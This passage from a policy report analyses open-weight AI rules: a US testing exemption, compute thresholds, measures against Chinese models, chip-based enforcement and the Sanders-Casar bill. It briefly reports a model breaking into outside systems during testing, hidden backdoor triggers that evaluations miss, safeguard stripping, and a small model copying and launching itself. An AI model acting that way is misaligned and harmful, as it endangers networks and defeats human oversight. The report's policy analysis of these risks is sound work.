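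Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI all signed the Accord and publish open weights, so it may bring outside scrutiny to some open models that the August framework doesn't cover. The Accord fits closed models better, though. An auditor can examine what Meta did before publishing Muse Spark Open, but Meta can't monitor the copies people now run themselves.

### Does the exemption leave out the riskier kind of release?

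MacCarthy's case against the exemption starts with Meta. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta was planning to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy writes that it makes no sense for the plan to publish to excuse the newer model from the tests, because any reason the government has for checking closed models applies to open ones too.

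A developer can't correct or recall published weights, so a test before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one, and the exemption removes that test.

The example supports the principle only weakly, though. Ramkumar's sources thought Meta might not have to submit its models, because they may fall short of the state of the art in hacking. If so, the ability threshold already excluded both versions of Muse Spark, and the exemption made no difference.

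The best defence of the exemption is currently that open models usually trail closed ones, so few of them would meet a "state-of-the-art" test. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its index of general ability. The gap in points is about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Testing the closed models first therefore gives the government some of the early warning that NTIA wanted.

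Defenders also worry that a slow review could hold back American open developers, whose models are supposed to compete with Chinese ones. The July industry letter, in the version Microsoft published, argues that American leadership depends less on any single frontier model than on a strong open ecosystem that spreads AI into every sector. But the order allows for only 30 days of early access, and the framework applies only to models with unusual hacking ability. A month's delay for perhaps a few models a year seems a modest burden, if the review really is that short.

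Testing open models can still be useful even though people can strip out the safeguards afterwards, because the order's test measures hacking ability, which removing the refusals doesn't take away. MacCarthy gives a weaker reply to the objection that such tests are pointless, which is that people can also remove safety features from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them. This is true up to a point, but a closed developer runs the fine-tuning service and can watch what customers do with it.

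If officials wait for an open model to reach the frontier before ending the exemption, the first such model will be exempt, and its weights will be public by the time the rule changes. They could avoid this by announcing now that the exemption ends for any model above a stated level of ability, whoever makes it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes a similar but stricter rule, under which all sufficiently capable models would have to be tested for hacking, biological weapons and escape from human control before gaining access to the American market. It notes that China already requires developers to submit models to a regulator before offering them to the public, though mainly to check that they follow its censorship rules.

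Just Security's plan would also let the government withdraw a model from the market if a later test found a fault. For an open model, that would mean removing it from download sites and hosts. By contrast, ending the August exemption would at most delay the publication of some very capable models, and it would not affect someone with Muse Glimmer on a laptop.

### Why the measure matters for people running models at home

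A rule covering models as capable as today's best could reach ordinary computers within about a year. According to Epoch AI, a single top gaming card that costs under $2,500, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, can run models that match the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. In April 2024, for example, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium, with 14 billion parameters, slightly beat the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on a test of graduate-level science. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. In July 2025, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG came within a point of OpenAI's o1, which was seven months old.

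Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports the same pattern on four measures of performance. But Epoch AI warns that the lag may be somewhat longer in real use, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. The data end in August 2025, when Epoch AI estimated a lag of 5 to 22 months for open models of any size. Its newer average is four months. If small models have kept up with large ones, the lag for models that run on a gaming card may have shrunk too.

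Suppose that in April 2026 a government had banned publishing the weights of any model more capable than that month's best closed models. By Epoch AI's estimate, models above that limit would start to fit on a gaming graphics card between October 2026 and April 2027. Those dates are only a guess for hacking ability, because the tests behind the estimate cover general knowledge and reasoning, and small models may do worse on long tasks. Still, within a year or two, a law meant for a few giant models would restrict what developers may publish for home computers.

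That may be the right result. An ability dangerous enough to justify the line is still dangerous when a model that has it can run on a cheaper machine, and it may be more dangerous because more people can use it unobserved. But supporters of such a line can't also promise that it will always affect only the largest developers.

A fixed compute line behaves differently. A card with 32 GB of memory can hold about 50 billion parameters at 4 bits and still have some room for text. To cross 10²⁶ FLOP, a model of that size would need

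10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 50 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹⁴ tokens

or about 330 trillion, nine times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. Few developers would spend that much on so small a model, so California's and New York's lines should leave home models alone for some time. Europe's line is less remote. The same model would cross it with 33 trillion tokens, and Qwen3 had 36 trillion. Even then the duties would fall on the developer, who might decide that a small free model isn't worth the trouble.

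Compute thresholds exempt small models partly because they don't track the abilities those models gain as training methods improve. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training. If the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year (an illustrative rate), an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three, below even the European threshold. Distillation widens the gap between compute and ability, because the developer of a small model can draw on a large one that somebody else paid to train. New York's original clause on distilled models was meant to close this gap, and it would have covered some models small enough to run on a laptop.

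A developer can calculate compute before training starts, and an auditor can check it against the bill for the chips. That is a great advantage over an ability score, which depends on the test, the tools the testers attach and how hard they try. The EU's combined approach seems sensible for that reason. Developers must examine their models if the amount of compute passes a threshold, and regulators can add a smaller model when the evidence justifies it. Governments can also update a compute threshold. SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, and the Commission can change the EU's threshold without a new law.

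The "state-of-the-art" threshold in the August framework is a third kind, because it moves with the best models. Even if officials ended the exemption for open weights, a model that runs on a gaming card and trails the best models by 6 to 12 months would almost never meet it. This protects home users from a rule that gradually extends to weaker models, but it also means an ability that alarmed the government in April could go untested the following spring in a model that anyone with a good gaming computer can run.

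## Judging a real case: proposals to restrict Chinese models in the United States

Rules based on computing power or ability mostly don't affect small models, at least for now. Since January 2025, members of Congress have also proposed rules based on where a model comes from. Such a rule can cover a 10 GB file on a laptop as easily as Kimi K3, so the American measures against Chinese models have come closest to affecting people who run models at home.

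### The import ban of January 2025

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. Nine days later Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. It would prohibit importing AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after the bill became law. The definition covers anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities. The bill has no threshold for size, ability or danger, and no exception for personal use. Wilful violations would carry the criminal penalties of American export-control law, up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for an individual.

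The legal risk of downloading DeepSeek would depend largely on when and from where someone did it. A person who downloaded the files from a server in China after the deadline would face the most risk. The risk of downloading from an American server is less clear, because the bill doesn't define importation and somebody else has already brought that file into the country. A copy already on a disk looks safe because the import ban mentions neither possession nor use, but its owner could not lawfully import the next version.

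Other parts of the bill would affect hobbyists. One would bar Americans from intentionally transferring "information relating to research" on AI directly to or from China, with fines of up to $1 million for an individual. Sending DeepSeek's engineers a correction to their code might violate this. The bill's definition of technology includes graphics processors, memory and hard drives made to run AI, so the import ban could cover a Chinese-assembled machine as well as the model on it. The bill would also ban exports of AI technology to China. A developer that posts weights on a public website can't easily keep Chinese users from downloading them, so the ban, read literally, could also end American open-weight releases.

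The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Its entry in AGORA (2025), a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed but not enacted. It will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Later proposals were narrower. In June 2025 members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act. The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025) describes the bill as requiring a public list of AI models from foreign adversaries, to keep those models out of federal agencies. In December 2025 Congress passed a still narrower ban in its annual defence act (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*). The act gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove from its systems AI made by DeepSeek, its parent High Flyer, or High Flyer's affiliates. Contractors may not use such AI on Pentagon contracts. The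 Secretary of Defense can make exceptions, for instance for scientific research or security testing.

### The threats of July 2026

By the following summer, officials were considering restrictions beyond the Pentagon. On 8 July, Cooper (2026), in *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI*, relayed a report that the government wanted to limit American companies' use of Chinese models, which many had adopted to cut costs. Eight days later, Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. One independent index ranked it third among all models and another ranked it second, according to Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Moonshot said K3 still trailed the strongest closed models.

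On the night of 23 July, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of building an internal platform for large-scale distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The next morning, Uren said the administration "seems certain" to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, and the industry's open letter against premature restrictions came out the same day. Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule on 27 July. Anthropic said that day that it had never sought a ban on open-weight models.

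*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had neither banned Chinese open models nor listed their developers over distillation. People who had downloaded K3 in July could still run it, and others could still download it.

A listing might not have changed that. The Entity List mainly restricts what Americans can send to a foreign company, not what they can receive from it. Z.ai had been on the list since January 2025, under the name Zhipu, but its models still drew hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, and the American company Hugging Face used one to investigate a break-in. A listing can delay a developer's next model by making American chips harder to obtain. The strictest sanctions could go further, because they bar Americans from most dealings with the company.

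### What the distillation dispute is about

Distillation in this dispute means training a model on answers collected from a rival's paid service. The White House had already accused China in April of doing this on an industrial scale, a week before two House committees opened an inquiry into Chinese AI, according to MeriTalk's *Congress opens inquiry into Chinese AI and data security concerns*.

The evidence suggests that Chinese developers distilled American models, though how much this helped them is a separate question. A joint report published on 20 November by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China refers to federal investigations into the practice. Those investigations found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which hide where requests come from. Outsiders can't check this in detail because the logs belong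 to the American companies and the government.

The second question is more open. The House report states that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Uren quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as writing that K3's performance can't "be explained away by distillation". OpenAI sells closed models and would gain if officials blamed K3's strength on copying, so Ball's doubt carries more weight than the same remark from Moonshot would. Lambert also thinks people overstate the effect of distillation, and expects it to matter less as training methods change.

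Even if distillation explained most of K3's ability, that would be a poor reason to stop people running it. The copying is finished by the time anyone downloads the weights. Private users pay Moonshot nothing, so losing those in America would hardly reduce its revenue, though it would get less publicity and fewer outside improvements. It makes more sense for the companies whose models are being copied to make distillation harder. In October Anthropic began preventing users from editing the earlier parts of a conversation with Claude, which Zhou describes as a way to make its reasoning harder to extract. Anthropic also strengthened the separation between its models. These steps affect its own customers without restricting people who run models locally.

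### Section 1651 and the problem of derivative models

The broadest proposal to get far in Congress is section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027, available as Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). It would extend the existing DeepSeek ban to AI from ten more Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu, Tencent and Huawei. The drafting looks hurried in places, and one entry refers to "the Chinese company Mistral-rival Minimax". The section would also require the Pentagon to issue guidance against other Chinese AI that the Secretary finds risky. Under present law, the Secretary need only consider issuing such guidance.

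The most far-reaching change is that the ban would cover "derivative models". The bill defines these as models whose "weights, parameters, or training outputs" come wholly or in material part from another model. It lists fine-tuning, quantisation, distillation and merging (combining the weights of two models) as examples.

A 4-bit copy of Qwen is clearly a derivative, and so is a Qwen model that a hospital in Ohio has fine-tuned on its own forms. Distillation is harder to classify. Suppose an American developer trains a new model on 15 trillion tokens, and 150 billion of them, or 1 per cent, come from answers that Qwen generated. The bill gives no percentage, so it is unclear whether 1 per cent is a "material part". Developers who collect training text from the web may not know how much of it came from Chinese models.

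The Senate's definition covers even the lightest fine-tuning and sets no point at which further work means a model no longer counts as Chinese in origin. The European rule described earlier has the opposite problem, because it misses light fine-tuning altogether. The Senate's approach is defensible if the worry is a flaw hidden in the original weights, which might survive a lot of retraining. It makes much less sense for a model that was only trained on some of Qwen's answers.

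The section would also define an entity that produces or provides such derivatives as a "covered artificial intelligence company". Read literally, this definition could include American businesses such as Airbnb, which runs customised versions of Qwen. The label would have limited consequences, because the Pentagon would still have to judge the company's AI a risk before excluding it, and the exclusion would apply only to the Pentagon's own systems and its contractors' work for it.

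The existing law restricts contractors only "with respect to the performance" of a Pentagon contract. An engineer can't use DeepSeek for that work, even offline on a personal laptop, but can use it on the same laptop for a hobby. Amazon and Microsoft can also sell to the Pentagon while hosting Chinese models for other customers. If Congress removed the quoted words, such companies might have to choose between defence contracts and offering the models, and the public could lose some of the places to run them. A 2018 law on Huawei and other Chinese equipment provides a precedent. It bars agencies from contracting with companies that make substantial use of that equipment anywhere in their business.

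Under a neighbouring provision, section 1652, the Pentagon would require a list of the models involved before signing a contract for anything that uses AI. The list would give each model's supplier, origin, "lineage" and licence, and the contractor would have to supply an updated version within 48 hours of a request. It would also include an "integrity reference", which usually means a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a hash can prove that a file is an exact copy of Qwen but can't reveal that a renamed, fine-tuned version began as Qwen. To learn that, the Pentagon would have to trust the contractor or compare the models' weights. Comparing weights works fairly well for light fine-tuning, which moves most weights only slightly, and badly for distillation, which needn't reuse any weights.

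By late August the House and Senate were reconciling their versions of the defence bill. Section 1651 takes effect only if the final act includes it.

### The House report: "Know What Is Running"

The two committees spent seven months on their joint report, which focuses on companies. Republican chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar signed it. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) cites figures from the report that show how common the use of these models has become. Airbnb's customised Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which was built into a larger system, could take six months.

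Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending records are a poor measure of how widely American businesses use the models. The report adds that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The recommendations grouped under "Know What Is Running" respond to this problem. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists two proposals that address it directly: a standard for recording where models come from, and a bill of materials for AI, the same idea as the Senate's list for Pentagon contractors. Other recommendations among the report's twelve would have the government evaluate Chinese models systematically and bar them from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power grids.

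None of the recommendations Smalley lists is aimed at private users, though the heading might alarm someone with Qwen on a laptop. A bill of materials is for a product that one organisation supplies to another, so the rule would affect a person using a model at home only if they sold software containing the model to a business that has to keep such a list.

*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that officials had considered a lighter measure, which would make businesses such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026), published by The Star in September, described a bill that would also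 publicise the risks of Chinese models, while promoting American open ones.

The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), another House bill, should be read with attention to its verbs. A ban on buying or deploying a model for an agency or business leaves private users alone, while a ban on importing, possessing or using one could apply to anybody. For the other measures, the differences are as follows:

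| Measure and status | Federal agency | Contractor | Ordinary company | Person with a copy on a laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's import ban (proposed January 2025, not enacted) | No new imports | No new imports | No new imports, and fines for joint research with China | No new imports; existing copy not mentioned |
| Section 1532 (law since December 2025) | Pentagon removes DeepSeek's AI | Can't use it on Pentagon contracts | No duty | No duty |
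| Section 1651 (Senate bill, June 2026) | Pentagon also removes AI from ten more companies, and derivatives | Can't use any of these on Pentagon contracts | No duty | No duty |
| Section 1652 (same bill) | Pentagon collects lists of models | Must supply and update the list | No duty | No duty |
| House report (recommendations only) | Evaluates Chinese models | No Chinese models in federal contract work | Barred from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure | No duty proposed |
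| Disclosure plan (under discussion in November 2026) | Would set the rule | Same as other companies | States its use of Chinese models online | No duty reported |

Industry has accepted some of these limits more readily than others. In early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, arguing that they benefit businesses in many sectors, partly by lowering AI costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). In its August letter on the defence bills (BSA, 2026), the group opposed a House amendment that would give contractors 72 hours to report Chinese-linked hardware, software or firmware found in their networks, but it did not list section 1651 among the provisions it opposed. Software companies may be willing to lose Chinese models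 in Pentagon work if they can keep them everywhere else, though an omission from one letter is weak evidence for that.

### Would the same reasons apply to an American model?

Supporters of these measures combine several arguments. One way to separate them is to ask how much of each would still apply if an American company had published the same weights.

Misuse is the main safety reason for restricting Chinese models, and it would apply just as much to American ones. The House report warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model for a few thousand dollars of computing, and cites the break-ins at South Korean banks. A criminal could do the same with an equally capable model from Meta. Yet section 1651 identifies models by company rather than by ability, so it treats a tiny Qwen model that sorts email the same as K3 and leaves out every American model, however good at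 hacking. The report's first group of recommendations, "Build the American Alternative", calls for a national effort to develop open-weight models. If misuse were the committees' main concern, that effort would need strict tests too, because success would give attackers another strong model to download.

Hidden behaviour is a safety reason that would apply in part. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase or situation, and then, for instance, write insecure code. The report warns that ordinary evaluations may miss such things, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose the trigger turns up in one of every million prompts. The chance that 10,000 random test prompts include it at least once is

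1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

or 1 per cent. An American employee could plant a trigger too, but the Chinese government can put pressure on Chinese companies and has more reason to want access to American networks. The danger also depends on what the model is allowed to do. A chatbot on a disconnected laptop has no way to send anything out. A model that writes code for a power company, or acts on its network, could do real damage. This supports keeping untrusted models out of defence systems and critical infrastructure much better than it supports stopping people from using one to summarise letters at home.

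Many people worry about where their data goes when they use Chinese AI. That is a good reason to avoid a service hosted in China, but the worry mostly disappears when users run the weights themselves. According to IANS, the committees themselves accept that hosting a model on American servers makes it much less likely that user data will go straight to China.

Dependence on a rival state is a security reason for restricting Chinese models, and it would not apply in the same form to an American model. The chairmen compare Chinese AI with Huawei's network equipment, which spread partly because it was cheap and which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. DoorDash's six months show that replacing AI can be slow too. But Huawei equipment needs parts and updates from its maker, while a downloaded model keeps working without its developer, and nobody in China can switch it off.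 Businesses depend on China mainly for the next version. The chairmen's comparison with DJI's drones also concerns future products, since they say the federal government moved in December 2025 to restrict new foreign-made drone models and components.

The remaining reasons are commercial. Distillation would be just as objectionable if one American company did it to another without permission, though officials would probably let the courts settle it. On price, the report notes that state funds and subsidised computing help Chinese developers bear heavy losses. But Meta also gives away Muse Glimmer, without Chinese state support, so a free model isn't in itself a sign of unfair trade. In a letter covered in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committees acknowledged that companies may choose Chinese models for their abilities, lower cost and ease of customisation.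 The press release for the report, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), describes one aim as checking whether companies have to choose between expensive American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

The arguments that single out China therefore concern government systems, infrastructure and trade, and the measures most likely to pass mostly target the same areas. If anything justified a limit on private users, it would be the risk of misuse, but a limit for that reason should be based on a model's capabilities and cover American models too.

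### If Beijing acts first

China's government may cut off the supply of Chinese models before Washington does. As described earlier, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, which the House report also mentions. Chinese developers had wanted foreign users partly as a way to gain acceptance abroad. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in November 2025 that it was necessary to be open "right now", which leaves room for a change later.

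The House committees treat a possible cut-off as part of a commercial trap, in which companies adopt a cheap model and then face new licence terms or lose access. Uren suggests a safety motive, since a government that keeps tight control at home is unlikely to be comfortable for long with companies publishing powerful hacking tools whose safeguards anyone can remove. Both explanations could be true, and the draft controls of October didn't show which motive mattered more.

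For an American running a model at home, a Chinese export limit would work much like an American ban on publication, though small models might still appear. An American ban based on origin would then have few new frontier models to block. It would apply mainly to older Chinese models and their many derivatives, which become less dangerous relative to the frontier every month.

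## Enforcing a limit on running models: hosts, clouds, chips and possession

Older models are the hardest to restrict because so many people already have copies. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether a government could implement one. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, or to a derivative hosted in Europe.

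The answers depend on whom the law regulates, because open release divides the control that a closed developer keeps. As dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* points out, one organisation may create a model, another distribute the files, a third fine-tune them and a fourth build the product. A government can put a duty on any of them, but each can stop only the activity it controls.

### Download sites and code repositories

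A government could order Hugging Face to take down a model's files. This would stop most people who don't already have a copy from getting one, and it would take the site little work if the order named one page. Removing derivatives would take more work, since the site would have to decide which of a popular model's thousands of variants counted. Removing the software that runs models from code repositories such as GitHub would do much wider damage, because a program like llama.cpp runs almost any open model, including the harmless ones.

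In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its pages on Hugging Face, including the one for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image model. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working, and within days other users had uploaded copies. Runway was acting on its own, so Hugging Face had no legal duty to refuse the copies. A ban would probably have kept them off the large sites without removing the model from the disks of people who had already downloaded it.

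A site could check who downloads a model instead of removing it. Özcan and colleagues suggest that some future weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes. Weights shared this way can easily leak, as Meta's LLaMA weights did in 2023. Verification would still leave a record of who had received a copy, which a government could later use to find the copies.

The Trump administration was reportedly weighing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. "Hosting" could mean offering the files for download, which matters to people who run models locally, or running the model for customers of an online service. A company unsure of its liability will tend to remove more models than the law requires, which could include small, harmless ones.

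### Cloud companies

A company that runs an open model for customers has most of the controls that a closed developer has, so a government could require it to screen requests or stop offering a model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) opposes the open release of frontier models because these controls don't apply to downloaded copies, though it would keep less capable models open. For a model as large as Kimi K3, rules for hosting companies would affect nearly everybody who uses it. They would mostly burden customers who can't afford their own servers, such as students and small companies.

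Other cloud companies just rent out machines and don't normally look at what their customers run. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. A large training run is fairly easy to notice because it occupies thousands of chips for weeks. Running a finished model is harder to notice because even K3 can run on 16 chips, and customers rent that many for all sorts of work.

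To enforce a ban on particular models, the company would have to inspect its customers' disks or memory, which would seriously compromise their confidentiality. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* gives classified and legally privileged material as examples of what could be exposed. It also mentions authorised security testing, which commercial AI services regularly refuse to help with.

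Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, "but only at the right chokepoints". Rented servers are a good chokepoint for the largest models but a useless one for a 10 GB model, which doesn't need a server.

### Whether restriction moves use out of sight

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access may move risks around without reducing them. Gomes expects people who lose a supervised service to turn to informal channels, foreign clouds and providers outside Western rules, where governments see less of what they do. Gomes also expects countries with few AI chips of their own to become more dependent on foreign companies.

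Gomes cites two pieces of evidence for this. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools.

Both show that some people get round restrictions, but not how many give up. This network was tiny compared with Nvidia's data-centre sales, which were more than $35 billion a quarter at the time, though there may have been others. The survey counted organisations, so one with 10,000 employees counted even if only one of them broke the rules. It also covered public AI tools in general, not open models that people run themselves.

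MacCarthy, by contrast, argues that a ban on a dangerous model would drive it underground, where most companies and users would find it about as unattractive as anything else on the dark web, even if they could still get it. On this view, a ban doesn't have to stop everyone to be useful.

Some invented numbers show when each side is right. Suppose that 100 people use a hosted open model for crime and the hosting company catches 30 of them, which leaves 70. The government then bans hosting the model. If 60 of the 100 give up and 40 move to a service that nobody supervises, 40 criminals remain and the ban has helped. If only 20 give up, 80 remain and it has made things worse. The ban reduces crime only if

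share who give up > share the hosting company was catching

Gomes's argument is therefore strongest where hosting companies supervise their customers well, and MacCarthy's is strongest where they barely supervise them. Nobody seems to have measured either share. The comparison also leaves out lawful users, who lose the service in both cases.

The argument is much weaker for people who run models at home, because nobody was supervising them to begin with. A ban on downloads could still make them worse off by sending them to unfamiliar websites, where somebody may have tampered with the files.

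### Building the limit into the chip

Gomes would leave weights widely available and put the supervision into the hardware. The main proposal is called FlexHEG, short for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees. It would give an AI chip a second processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure, that checks whether the chip is following an agreed set of rules. It could certify, for example, that a training run had used less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing anything else about the model. Gomes proposes three rules to start with:

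1. The chip keeps a signed record of any training run above a set size.
2. The most capable models run only on approved machines, which prevents unauthorised copies.
3. The chip reports regularly that it is complying. If it misses a report, it loses some of its abilities but doesn't shut down at once.

A chip without an internet connection could check a stored licence and have it renewed later.

The rule about approved machines restricts how people deploy models, although Gomes writes that these rules don't. Anyone can run ordinary published weights on an old machine that has no second processor. To prevent this, a developer would have to encrypt the weights so that only approved chips could unlock them. Such a model would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, so for frontier models this alternative to restricting publication comes close to restricting it.

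Replacing the hardware would also take years. Gomes accepts that the full mechanism would mostly go into new chips, and compares the transition to the gradual elimination of ozone-destroying chemicals. If owners replaced a fifth of their machines every year, the share of today's machines still in use after five years would be

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about a third. Several generations of open models would appear during the transition. Gomes answers that hardware controls only have to make evasion harder, much as door locks are worth having although they don't prevent every burglary. This is a fair point, but it is the same one that MacCarthy makes in favour of banning dangerous models.

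The proposal is mainly about data-centre chips, and extending it to gaming cards would be difficult. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card designed to run at half speed when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, but within weeks the company accidentally released software that switched the limit off. Mining is also easier to detect than running a language model, because it is one specific calculation. Language models mostly multiply large grids of numbers, and so do modern games when they use small neural networks to sharpen the picture. A limit strict enough to stop a 10 GB model would probably spoil those games.

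### Chips that report where they are

A location check is simpler. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster than light,

distance ≤ speed of light × delay ÷ 2

If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to reply to a server, it can be at most 1,500 km from that server. Using several servers in different places can narrow the chip's location to a country or region. The check doesn't reveal which model the chip is running.

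The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require such checks on powerful chips before companies export them. Its purpose is to stop smuggling to China. The bill borrows its list of products from the export rules, which score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it works on. Gaming cards need a score of at least 4,800 to be on the list. By Nvidia's specifications, the RTX 5090 scores

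419 × 16 = 6,704

so the bill would cover Nvidia's top gaming card when it goes abroad. It would not cover the same card sold and used in Ohio, although Nvidia might find it cheaper to build the check into every card.

Gomes reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, wants to go further and require a continuing licence for chips that power a defined category of frontier models, with location limits and protection against tampering. A machine running a small model would presumably not be covered.

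### The 16-chip limit in a draft treaty

The strictest proposed limit on hardware comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, built around an agreement between the United States and China. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10²². Any connected group of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a facility that inspectors can monitor.

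How many gaming cards is that? Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The RTX 5090 manages about 209.5 trillion at the same precision, keeping running totals in 32 bits as is usual in training. The limit is therefore

16 × 989 ÷ 209.5 ≈ 76 cards

A faster but less accurate setting doubles the card's speed to 419 trillion operations per second, so about 38 cards would reach the limit. At 575 watts each, the 76 cards needed at the slower setting would draw about 44 kilowatts, close to the entire electricity supply of a large American house, so hardly any private person would cross the limit by accident.

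The limit is based on arithmetic speed, not memory, so it would allow some surprisingly capable machines. The four linked Mac Studios that can run Kimi K3 would be well below the limit, since each would have to be as fast as four H100s for the group to reach it. The two-server installation of K3 described earlier would be exactly at the limit, because its 16 H200 chips have more memory than H100s but do arithmetic at the same speed.

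People at home would notice the limit on training much more. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier table took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP to train, which is just within the draft treaty's maximum. Qwen3-32B took about seven times the maximum, although it fits on a gaming card. The draft aims to preserve access to current AI applications, so people could keep using what they have. But nobody could train another model like Qwen3-32B without a method that needs much less computing.

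### Would the Sanders-Casar bill apply at home?

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would permanently ban AI that outperforms humans in most domains and AI that could destroy or disempower humanity. Development of systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set rules. After that, companies that build or sell such systems would need a charter. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

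None of the published accounts mentions a limit on the hardware a person may own. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and most models that fit on a laptop are below the computing threshold. But Llama 3.1 405B is above the threshold, and a high-end workstation can run it. The pause applies to development, so keeping a copy should be lawful, but it is unclear whether fine-tuning one at home would count as development.

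The permanent ban is broader. Sanders and Casar wrote in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary issued before the bill was introduced, that no "person or entity" may develop or deploy a banned system, so the ban isn't limited to companies. They also included systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level, which matters for open weights because anyone can modify them. The summary also provides for supervised destruction of banned systems. If "deploy" includes running a model privately, the ban could one day apply to a copy on somebody's disk.

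Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Read literally, this could include even small models. In the Hugging Face demonstration mentioned earlier, Muse Glimmer, which runs on a laptop, finds or makes a compressed copy of itself and starts it. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign to watch for, which would be a much milder rule.

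The sponsors are clearly thinking of large developers, and Roll Call describes the approval requirement as applying before "public deployment". Excluding private use from the definition of "deploy" would remove most of the doubt about whether the bill covers it. The question is unlikely to matter soon, since Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department*, sees little chance of the bill passing a Republican-controlled Congress. Like Hawley's import ban, it lapses on 3 January 2027 unless it has passed.

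### Britain's offence of possessing an image generator

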